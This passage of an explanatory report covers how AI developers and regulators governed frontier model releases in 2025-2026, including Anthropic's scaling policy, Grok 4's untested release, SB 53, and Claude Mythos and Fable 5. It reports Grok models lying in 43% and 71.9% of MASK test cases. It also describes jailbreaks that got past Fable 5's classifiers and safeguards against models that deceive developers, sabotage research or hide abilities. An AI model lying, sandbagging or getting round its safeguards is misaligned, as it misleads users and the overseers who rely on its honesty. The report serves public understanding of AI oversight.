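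METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), who quotes the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

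Anthropic was being cautious when it declared the crossing based on a forecast, and it did so just before selling shares to the public. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* gives 19 November as the planned first day of trading. The filing may also have been in the company's interest, because investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important risk.

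Crossing such a threshold has very different consequences under the two versions of the policy. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, AI R&D-5, which also counted progress that Anthropic projected but had not yet observed. A model that crossed it needed at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop thieves working for a state. If Anthropic could not provide that, it would have had to hold the model back or use the exception for dangerous rivals. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish risk reports that outsiders review. These tasks are demanding, but Anthropic can keep developing models while it does them.

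### What makes a company keep its own rule

A company that cares only about its own costs will keep a safety rule if keeping it costs less than either breaking or rewriting it. Suppose a rule requires a delay that would cost $2 billion. Breaking the rule openly would cost $3 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and resignations, but rewriting it first would cost $500 million in bad publicity. The company will rewrite the rule, and making the penalty for breaking it ten times larger would not change that, because the company never breaks it.

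Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests that preparing safeguards before they are needed makes a rule easier to keep. Personal values can also give a company a reason not to rewrite its rules, beyond anything in a contract, if its chief executive would be ashamed to abandon a promise or its engineers would leave over it. Self-written rules therefore depend heavily on the individual judgement they are supposed to restrain.

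SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking a published framework, but a developer can change the framework first. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Calvin considers it weaker than the scaling policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. An employee may therefore find a breach of the scaling policy that does not break the law.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change to the policy, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company publishes the change no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders have a record of it but not necessarily time to object beforehand. The people who propose the change are also people whose decisions the old rule would have constrained.

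### Should early rules be easy to revise?

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, has argued that companies should be able to revise their safety rules. When a company writes its first safety framework, it knows little about what future models will do or which tests will work. If it could never correct its mistakes, it would promise only what it was sure it could do, or nothing at all. Companies may therefore do more good by adopting a rough rule and improving it with use than by waiting for a perfect one that comes too late.

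The history of the scaling policy partly supports him. In 2023, when language models mostly answered questions in a chat window, Anthropic required its tests to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. It then discovered that nobody could measure such a margin reliably. Keeping the rule would have produced impressive numbers without improving safety much. The rough early version also led to classifiers that Anthropic might not otherwise have built so soon, and gave other companies something to copy.

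Non-binding goals can also produce results. Version 3.0 introduced public targets on which Anthropic grades itself. One was to find jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reported meeting this target in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

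But the argument from poor knowledge justifies some revisions better than others. It works best when a company has learned something about the danger or how to measure it, as with the safety margin. The change to the pause promise rested mainly on what Anthropic had learned about governments, its competitors and the cost of the highest safeguards. A sensible company takes such facts into account, but a rule written in advance is meant to withstand them, because pressure from competitors was predictable in 2023 and a company will nearly always be able to cite it as a reason to continue.

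Uncertainty can also be a reason to make a rule stricter. Under its own burden of proof, Anthropic should add protection when it cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, and keep it until it can. It followed that reasoning with Opus 4, when the extra protection was practical.

A company could keep revising its rules and still make them harder to escape under pressure. It could correct its testing methods at once, but let a weaker safeguard or a weaker promise to stop take effect only after a fixed period, and never for a model already in training. This delay would occasionally preserve a bad rule. For example, Anthropic would have had to keep its three-month testing schedule for perhaps two more rounds if six months' notice had been required. A twelve-month notice period would have kept its old promise to pause in force in November 2026, when it decided it had met the threshold for AI research.

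## Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2: release without published safety tests, and what the law now requires

Anthropic rewrote its safety rules in public, so outsiders could at least see what it had given up. They learn much less when a developer releases a frontier model without publishing safety tests, as xAI did with Grok 4 in July 2025 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with V3.2 that December. No American law forbade this at the time. California has required large developers to publish their safety test results since January 2026, and since August the EU has been able to fine developers that neglect serious risks.

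### A system card six weeks late

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. At the Seoul summit a year earlier, it had promised to disclose what its models could do, which uses were inappropriate and how it assessed their risks. It did not answer questions about whether a card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. It is therefore likely that xAI ran some tests, but nobody outside could tell which ones, how well it ran them or what it found.

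Users soon found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, which xAI tried to fix by changing the model's instructions. An anonymous researcher who tried the model thought it had "no meaningful safety guardrails", according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, ran its own tests. Its product page, *Grok 4*, warns that the model is more likely to produce harmful content than other models Microsoft has tested and offers, and that it scored lower on safety and jailbreak tests.

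xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on written questions about problems in virology experiments, a test on which human experts score about 22%. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons. With its safeguards on, the model answered at most about 1% of harmful questions, even when testers added jailbreaks, but it still carried out 14% of the harmful tasks in a test of AI agents. xAI judged the overall risk to be low.

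These results describe the model that customers could use in August. xAI attributed much of the improvement to safeguards such as an instruction to refuse harmful requests, but did not say when it had added them. People who used Grok 4 in July may have had access to its biology skills without these safeguards. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that about a week after the card appeared, the model still complied with a direct request for a way to make sarin, a nerve gas, though it refused soon afterwards.

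Along with the card, xAI published its safety framework, which included the 50% limit on lying in the MASK test. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases. A week later xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied in 71.9% of cases. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because the model was less capable than Grok 4 and people would mostly use it to write code, but the framework contained no such exception. The critics could tell that the model exceeded the limit only because xAI had published both the limit and the result.

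xAI has since published more. It stated in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, that it had tested that model before release. By April 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), it was covering weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The timing for Grok 4.5 is less clear. The model launched on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026), but xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has the date 14 July. That is also the day on which the model went on the EU market, according to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). There may have been an earlier version of the card, since xAI does revise them. It changed xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) five days after the original date and corrected several results.

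The Grok 4.5 card is longer than the first one, but xAI describes its main purpose as showing "where this model is most useful". The model scored 65.5% on the virology test, and xAI called its knowledge "sub-threshold". A year earlier, in 2025, xAI had called similar scores superhuman. It used only the written questions then, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the two descriptions raise the question of where xAI sets the threshold.

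### DeepSeek V3.2 and the meaning of silence

DeepSeek published V3.2 with open weights. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the model's system card mentioned no pre-release safety tests. He acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run some without publishing the results, and he thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. He worried about a later model, because a developer has to discover a danger before it publishes the weights. For example, people found after Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released that the image generator could produce child sexual abuse material. Copies kept circulating after the model was officially withdrawn.

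Open weights do make independent testing easier, as METR's work on DeepSeek's models shows, but such tests come after the release.

The absence of published safety tests is stronger evidence that a model wasn't tested when developers usually publish their results. Suppose developers test 70 of 100 new models and publish results for 90% of those they test. Then 37 models are released without results, 7 tested and 30 untested, so a model released without results has an 81% chance of being untested. If developers publish results for only 40% of the models they test, 72 models are released without results, and the chance falls to 42%.

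American developers usually published system cards in 2025, so xAI's silence was a bad sign, although Hendrycks's statement is some evidence to the contrary. DeepSeek's silence is weaker evidence. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) cautions that self-governance and information-sharing are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China relies on them less because it already regulates advanced AI. Still, a foreign user who downloads V3.2 cannot see what DeepSeek may have told the Chinese government. Hashim feared that DeepSeek's silence would also strengthen American companies' case for cutting corners, since they could argue that dangerous models would exist anyway.

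### Criticism from rival companies

Because no rule required xAI to publish a card, researchers at rival companies tried to enforce the custom by criticising xAI in public. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had published some cards late, but said they at least tested their models and documented the findings. Boaz Barak of OpenAI also objected, and wrote that he had been reluctant to comment "since I work at a competitor", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*.

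Both men worked for companies that could gain if customers distrusted Grok, but anyone could check their main complaint by seeing whether xAI had published a card. They also risked less by complaining than an xAI employee would have. Such criticism is one way that people's values can restrain release decisions at companies where they have no say.

It is hard to tell how much the criticism achieved. xAI published a card within six weeks and stated that it had tested its next model before release, as the critics had asked. But the law may have mattered more, since the EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 and xAI noted that the card covered versions available in the EU. There is less sign of an effect on DeepSeek, which still had no published safety framework in June 2026. Public shaming probably works best on a company that hires from the same pool of researchers and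 sells to the same customers as its critics.

### What the law requires before a release

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must do before release | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a report on the model. Large developers must include their risk assessments and follow a published framework | The state's Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
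| The EU's AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with the strictest duties usually starting at 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, then assess and reduce its systemic risks | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in California | A new state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
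| The White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Nothing binding. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor | None |

SB 53 requires the developer to publish the report by the time it gives anyone outside the company access to the model. Every covered developer must list basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include the results of their risk assessments (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53*). If they make a material change to their framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The law sets no minimum standard for the tests, so a company whose framework calls for little testing can comply with a report that contains few results.

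California's Attorney General can sue a developer that publishes nothing or makes materially false statements about its compliance, but members of the public cannot, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Enforcement therefore requires staff who understand AI, and the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was building up that expertise in early 2026, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. He was also investigating xAI over sexualised images made with Grok.

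The EU's code of practice details how developers can comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards, normally before they put the model on the market. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, while the largest Californian fine for one violation would be about $1 million.

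Neither law would necessarily have applied to DeepSeek V3.2. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. V3.2 builds on V3, for which DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Further training would have added to this, but V3.2 is probably still below both thresholds. The Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below the EU threshold if it judges the model capable enough, but California's law has no such option.

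Published reports also have the weakness that the company writes them. An auditor can check whether it ran the tests it describes. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 omitted the requirement. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, has predicted that audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois has gone further than California by including audits in its SB 315.

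The White House Accord also refers to an outside auditor, but the companies can ignore the accord without breaking any law. The Associated Press described it in September 2026 as an agreement to "self-police". Its main advantage is that all six companies accepted it at once, so none has to fear taking on the burden alone. The Seoul promises had the same advantage, and xAI still neglected them.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

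OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the release had broken SB 53, which had taken effect five weeks earlier, because OpenAI had not followed its own framework.

OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached that threshold, but could not rule it out. According to the Midas Project, the framework then required safeguards against a model that might deceive its developers, sabotage their research or hide its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have them.

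OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It wrote in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its staff, including the Safety Advisory Group. A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

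OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking but soon loses track of a plan would struggle to sabotage a research programme. However, OpenAI assumed that the model might be a dangerous hacker because it could not rule this out, but did not make the same cautious assumption about autonomy, for which it admitted it had no robust test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also seen the model continue to make progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of the model inside the company would not have been adequate if the framework did require safeguards.

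Nathan Calvin, whose organisation Encode was a sponsor of SB 53, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 holds companies only to plans they write themselves. Critics also argued that OpenAI should have corrected the wording before the release.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No ruling or fine appears to have followed. The dispute shows that when a law enforces a company's own rules, somebody has to decide what an unclear rule means. If the company can decide after a release, vague writing protects it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a regulator could treat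 safety frameworks the same way. Companies would then have a reason to write clearly, though some might promise less instead.

Without OpenAI's system card, the Midas Project would have had little to work with. OpenAI also disclosed in the card that red teamers had spent 1,375 hours attacking one of its safeguards and found six universal jailbreaks, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had needed only about ten hours to develop one. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had other safeguards, such as closing the accounts of abusers. In its Grok 4 card, xAI reported almost no successful jailbreaks, but it had used a prepared set of attacks and did not mention people searching for new ones. OpenAI's results are more informative even though they look worse, and if readers punish a company for publishing such results, it will learn to run easier tests.

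### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

Few customers or politicians will read a long system card, so outside comparisons like the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index are helpful. The summer 2026 edition, which includes the whistleblowing scores given earlier, uses 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff drew on public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

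| Developer | Overall grade | Points | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

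The top three companies did better at sharing information than at assessing risk. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers complained that it had no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crossed a threshold, and that it published nothing on how well its models could do AI research. xAI included such a test in the Grok 4.5 card in July, after the institute had finished collecting evidence. Mistral, a French company, came last even though the EU has some of the strictest AI laws.

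The index is useful for comparing companies and tracking one company over time, but its grades don't estimate how likely a model is to cause harm. The experts choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check why a company got a C rather than a D. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will score badly. The institute also campaigns on AI. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute.

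### Should a regulator approve releases?

SB 53 makes a developer describe the risks of its model, but the developer still decides whether to release it. In June 2026 Dario Amodei argued that governments should have more power than this. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators must certify before they can carry passengers. He proposes that:

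- qualified third parties test every model above a certain amount of training compute for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research;
- the government can block or reverse a release if those tests point to an unacceptable risk;
- the law limits this power to those four risks and protects companies from political favouritism.

The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

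The main argument for requiring approval is that a company's leaders gain a great deal from a launch, while other people bear much of the risk. A fine comes too late if the harm is irreversible. A second decision-maker also catches some honest mistakes. But, as in the GPT-2 case, each extra approval required raises the chance that somebody blocks a good model.

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. He reports that when Anthropic wrote rigid rules for itself, minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance work, while the company missed some of the biggest risks. In the same essay, he complains that drug regulators typically take seven to eight years to approve a treatment. If AI regulators were anywhere near as slow, people would wait years for useful models.

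Another objection is that approval favours large, established companies. Suppose the required tests and paperwork cost $20 million. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, but a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. Fewer start-ups would compete, and the large companies could afford the best lobbyists when the government revised the rules. Amodei runs one of those companies, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. A compute threshold exempts small developers only while they build small models, so it doesn't help a start-up trying to catch up with the leaders. It may also miss an efficiently trained model such as V3.2.

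Two technology groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, had already opposed the much milder SB 53, according to a California Assembly analysis, while Anthropic supported it. This doesn't fit the claim that the whole industry wants regulation to keep out newcomers.

Even without an approval system, governments can block releases. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, under rules meant for exports. A law that names the risks, the tests and a route of appeal would make such orders easier to predict and challenge, though people who distrust the government may see the suspension as a reason not to give it more power.

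The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for powerful open-weight models, because their release can't be corrected later. Approval is also hardest to enforce for these models, since an American regulator could stop American companies from hosting a Chinese model but could hardly stop people from downloading it. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, a government could require an audit and let the developer go ahead if the regulator hadn't objected within, say, 30 days. This deadline would limit delays, but an understaffed regulator would let models through without a proper check.

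## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: access limited to selected users

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic feared criminals and hostile states would misuse it. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software before other developers had similar models. Two months later, it released a model of the same class to the public, and the US government intervened within three days.

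### Why Anthropic withheld it

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic's staff reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before letting colleagues use it widely. This was the company's first such review, held because a misbehaving model could damage its own systems. Internal use began on 24 February. Staff found that Mythos Preview could discover zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers don't know about, and write working attacks on them with almost no human help.

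One of these flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic used its own judgement in withholding Mythos Preview from general release. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company concluded that catastrophic risks of the kinds its scaling policy covers remained low, and it added in a footnote that the policy did not require it to hold the model back.

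The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the model's hacking abilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. The model was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

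The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on the first simulation could be luck, since two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. Completing the harder simulation is better evidence of progress, because no model had done so before.

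AISI had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If a rival was already close, Anthropic could not expect limiting access to Mythos Preview to protect anyone for long.

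### Who received it, and on what terms

Anthropic called the limited release Project Glasswing. Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

The selected users could use the model only for cybersecurity, mainly to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can use and inspect. Anthropic promised these partners up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days what it had learned. It planned to develop stronger safeguards and try them first on a less dangerous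 model.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their software could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

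Those requirements matter because limiting a release to selected users works only if security keeps everyone else out. According to the blog Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

### What defenders gained

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. These results are not fully independent evidence, because Anthropic relayed them and its partners were using the product for free. But the Firefox fixes benefit anyone who installs the new version, including people who will never have access to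 Mythos.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures show how slowly the discovery of a flaw leads to a repair:

| Stage reached by 22 May | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a flaw | 6,202 |
| People checked the report | 1,752 |
| They found a real flaw | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the software's maintainers | 530 |
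| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that only the model had rated as serious. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calculated that maintainers had fixed 97 (6%) of the 1,596 flaws of every severity that Anthropic had told them about.

Anthropic expected the number to rise, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and some fix flaws without announcing it. But it acknowledged that many maintainers, often volunteers, were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Businesses fixing their own code were much faster. In three weeks they patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, which any customer could buy, so defenders did not always need the most powerful model.

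### Claude Fable 5: release and suspension

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos. On 2 June it wrote that it had "yet to develop" them. A week later, on 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company had changed its position. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch, so it may have finished the work. Still, a week gave outsiders little time to check what had changed.

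The main change was to the classifiers that detect misuse. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons. Fable 5's also covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier detected such a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead of Fable 5. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days so that staff could look for attacks spread over many requests.

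Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic aimed to make any remaining jailbreak require so much time and effort that the company could detect and stop it before anyone used it widely.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. The weaker model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but a biologist would run into the safeguards far more often than a novelist would. Cyber defenders in Project Glasswing could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards.

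On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off all users. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

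Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that this was a minor gap. When the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also increased interruptions to ordinary programming. The government lifted its order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

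If Anthropic's account is right, the order prevented little harm. It also took Mythos 5 away from defenders, and the government did not approve its return to a set of American organisations until 26 June. Officials had a reason to act, since they could not know at first whether the method would also work for more dangerous tasks. An order that covered only the public version would have given them time to find out while defenders kept their access.

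To make such decisions less arbitrary, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon method would score low on the first measure. A government using the scale could decide in advance what score would lead it to step in.

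### What the delay cost Anthropic

In October, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record on X. He claimed that the company had held Mythos back for four months, according to Constantin's *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (2026). He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. He also said that many companies had used the time to strengthen their systems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026).

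Limiting access cost Anthropic sales, but probably less than four months' worth. Fable 5 came out 105 days after employees first used Mythos Preview, and ordinary testing would have taken some of that time. Anthropic may also have lacked the computers to serve everyone sooner. Even in June, it planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, until it had more capacity. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay each cause explains, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have launched.

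### Release early or wait?

OpenAI has long favoured iterative deployment, releasing models early and in gradual steps. Its supporters argue that testers can't foresee everything users will do, and that faults are easier to fix while models are still fairly weak. Schools, companies and governments also adapt better to a series of small changes than to one large one. If developers keep their best models private for years, the public may face a sudden jump in capability when one is released or leaks.

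Earlier releases give this argument some support. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's own tests had missed it. Fable 5 also launched with a gap that Anthropic had not closed after more than 1,000 hours of paid attacks.

The opposing argument is that learning from mistakes works only if people can recover from them. A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot, but it can't make stolen medical records private again or undo the harm to patients when an attack shuts down a hospital. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that attackers with Mythos Preview would have had new ways to break into essentially all the world's software. He admits he was relying on Anthropic's word, but thinks a false claim would quickly have backfired, given how many large technology companies had agreed to take part. He contrasts this specific danger with the vague worries about GPT-2. Willison,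 who had no access to the model, also thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

A temporary delay in releasing a model is unusually useful when the danger comes from software flaws, because defenders can use the time to fix them. If there are 100 serious flaws and defenders fix a tenth of those remaining each week, 39 are left after nine weeks (100 × 0.9⁹), the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. Nine more weeks would reduce this to 15, removing only 24 flaws, compared with 61 in the first nine weeks. If defenders fix only 1% a week, 91 flaws remain after nine weeks and the delay achieves little. The slow repair of open-source software is therefore a better argument for paying maintainers than for withholding models longer.

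The two positions are closer than they seem. Project Glasswing was itself a gradual release, expanding from 50 organisations to 200 and then to the public with safeguards. Its announcement also led many organisations to check their code with models already on sale, so some people could adapt without access to Mythos. Anthropic departed from usual iterative deployment mainly by giving defenders access first.

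### Who should choose the users?

When a company limits access, it also decides who gets an advantage. Romero (*What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, 2026) imagines an honest user complaining that Anthropic is centralising AI and keeping powerful models for itself and its partners. He agrees that Anthropic is doing this but thinks the danger justifies it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the best cyber tools, yet by early June it had chosen about 200 to receive access.

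This choice benefited wealthy companies. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview got further when the testers spent more on computing. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, cites Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Some of the free usage went to companies that could most easily have paid for it, while a small software firm outside the programme lacked both the money and access to the model.

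The best reply is that people can benefit from the model without having access to it. Millions of people who have never heard of the Linux Foundation depend on its software, so one repair there can protect more of them than thousands of separate accounts would. Opening the model to everyone would also have treated attackers and defenders equally, which is a poor kind of fairness when repairs take weeks. This justifies choosing organisations by how many people depend on them, but not letting the developer choose alone, especially when some of the candidates are its customers or competitors.

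A government could choose the users instead, but officials have their own priorities, as the June order showed. It sorted people by nationality, so a foreign engineer protecting an American hospital would have lost access while an American with no role in security could have kept it. Anthropic also makes political choices about access, and Amodei counted turning away companies under Chinese control among its safety decisions. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over the work of Project Glasswing. Such a body could publish its criteria, explain refusals and hear appeals, much like the neutral board that researchers proposed in 2021 for staged releases.

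Anthropic has since partly replaced invitations with applications. In October it opened three levels of cyber access that security teams can apply for, and by November vetted defenders and life scientists could use a newer version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI placed similar limits on the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra in September. An application process lets small organisations request access, but the company still sets the criteria and decides who meets them.

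## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026: precautions before training, and a cancelled release

After training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided who could use it. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's models did damage before anyone outside the company could use it, so limits on customer access could not have prevented the harm. OpenAI paused training twice, released GPT-6 Astra with its strongest hacking features restricted, and cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra.

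### How the Preparedness Framework decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability. A model that reaches High adds to an existing danger, while one that reaches Critical creates a new kind of danger.

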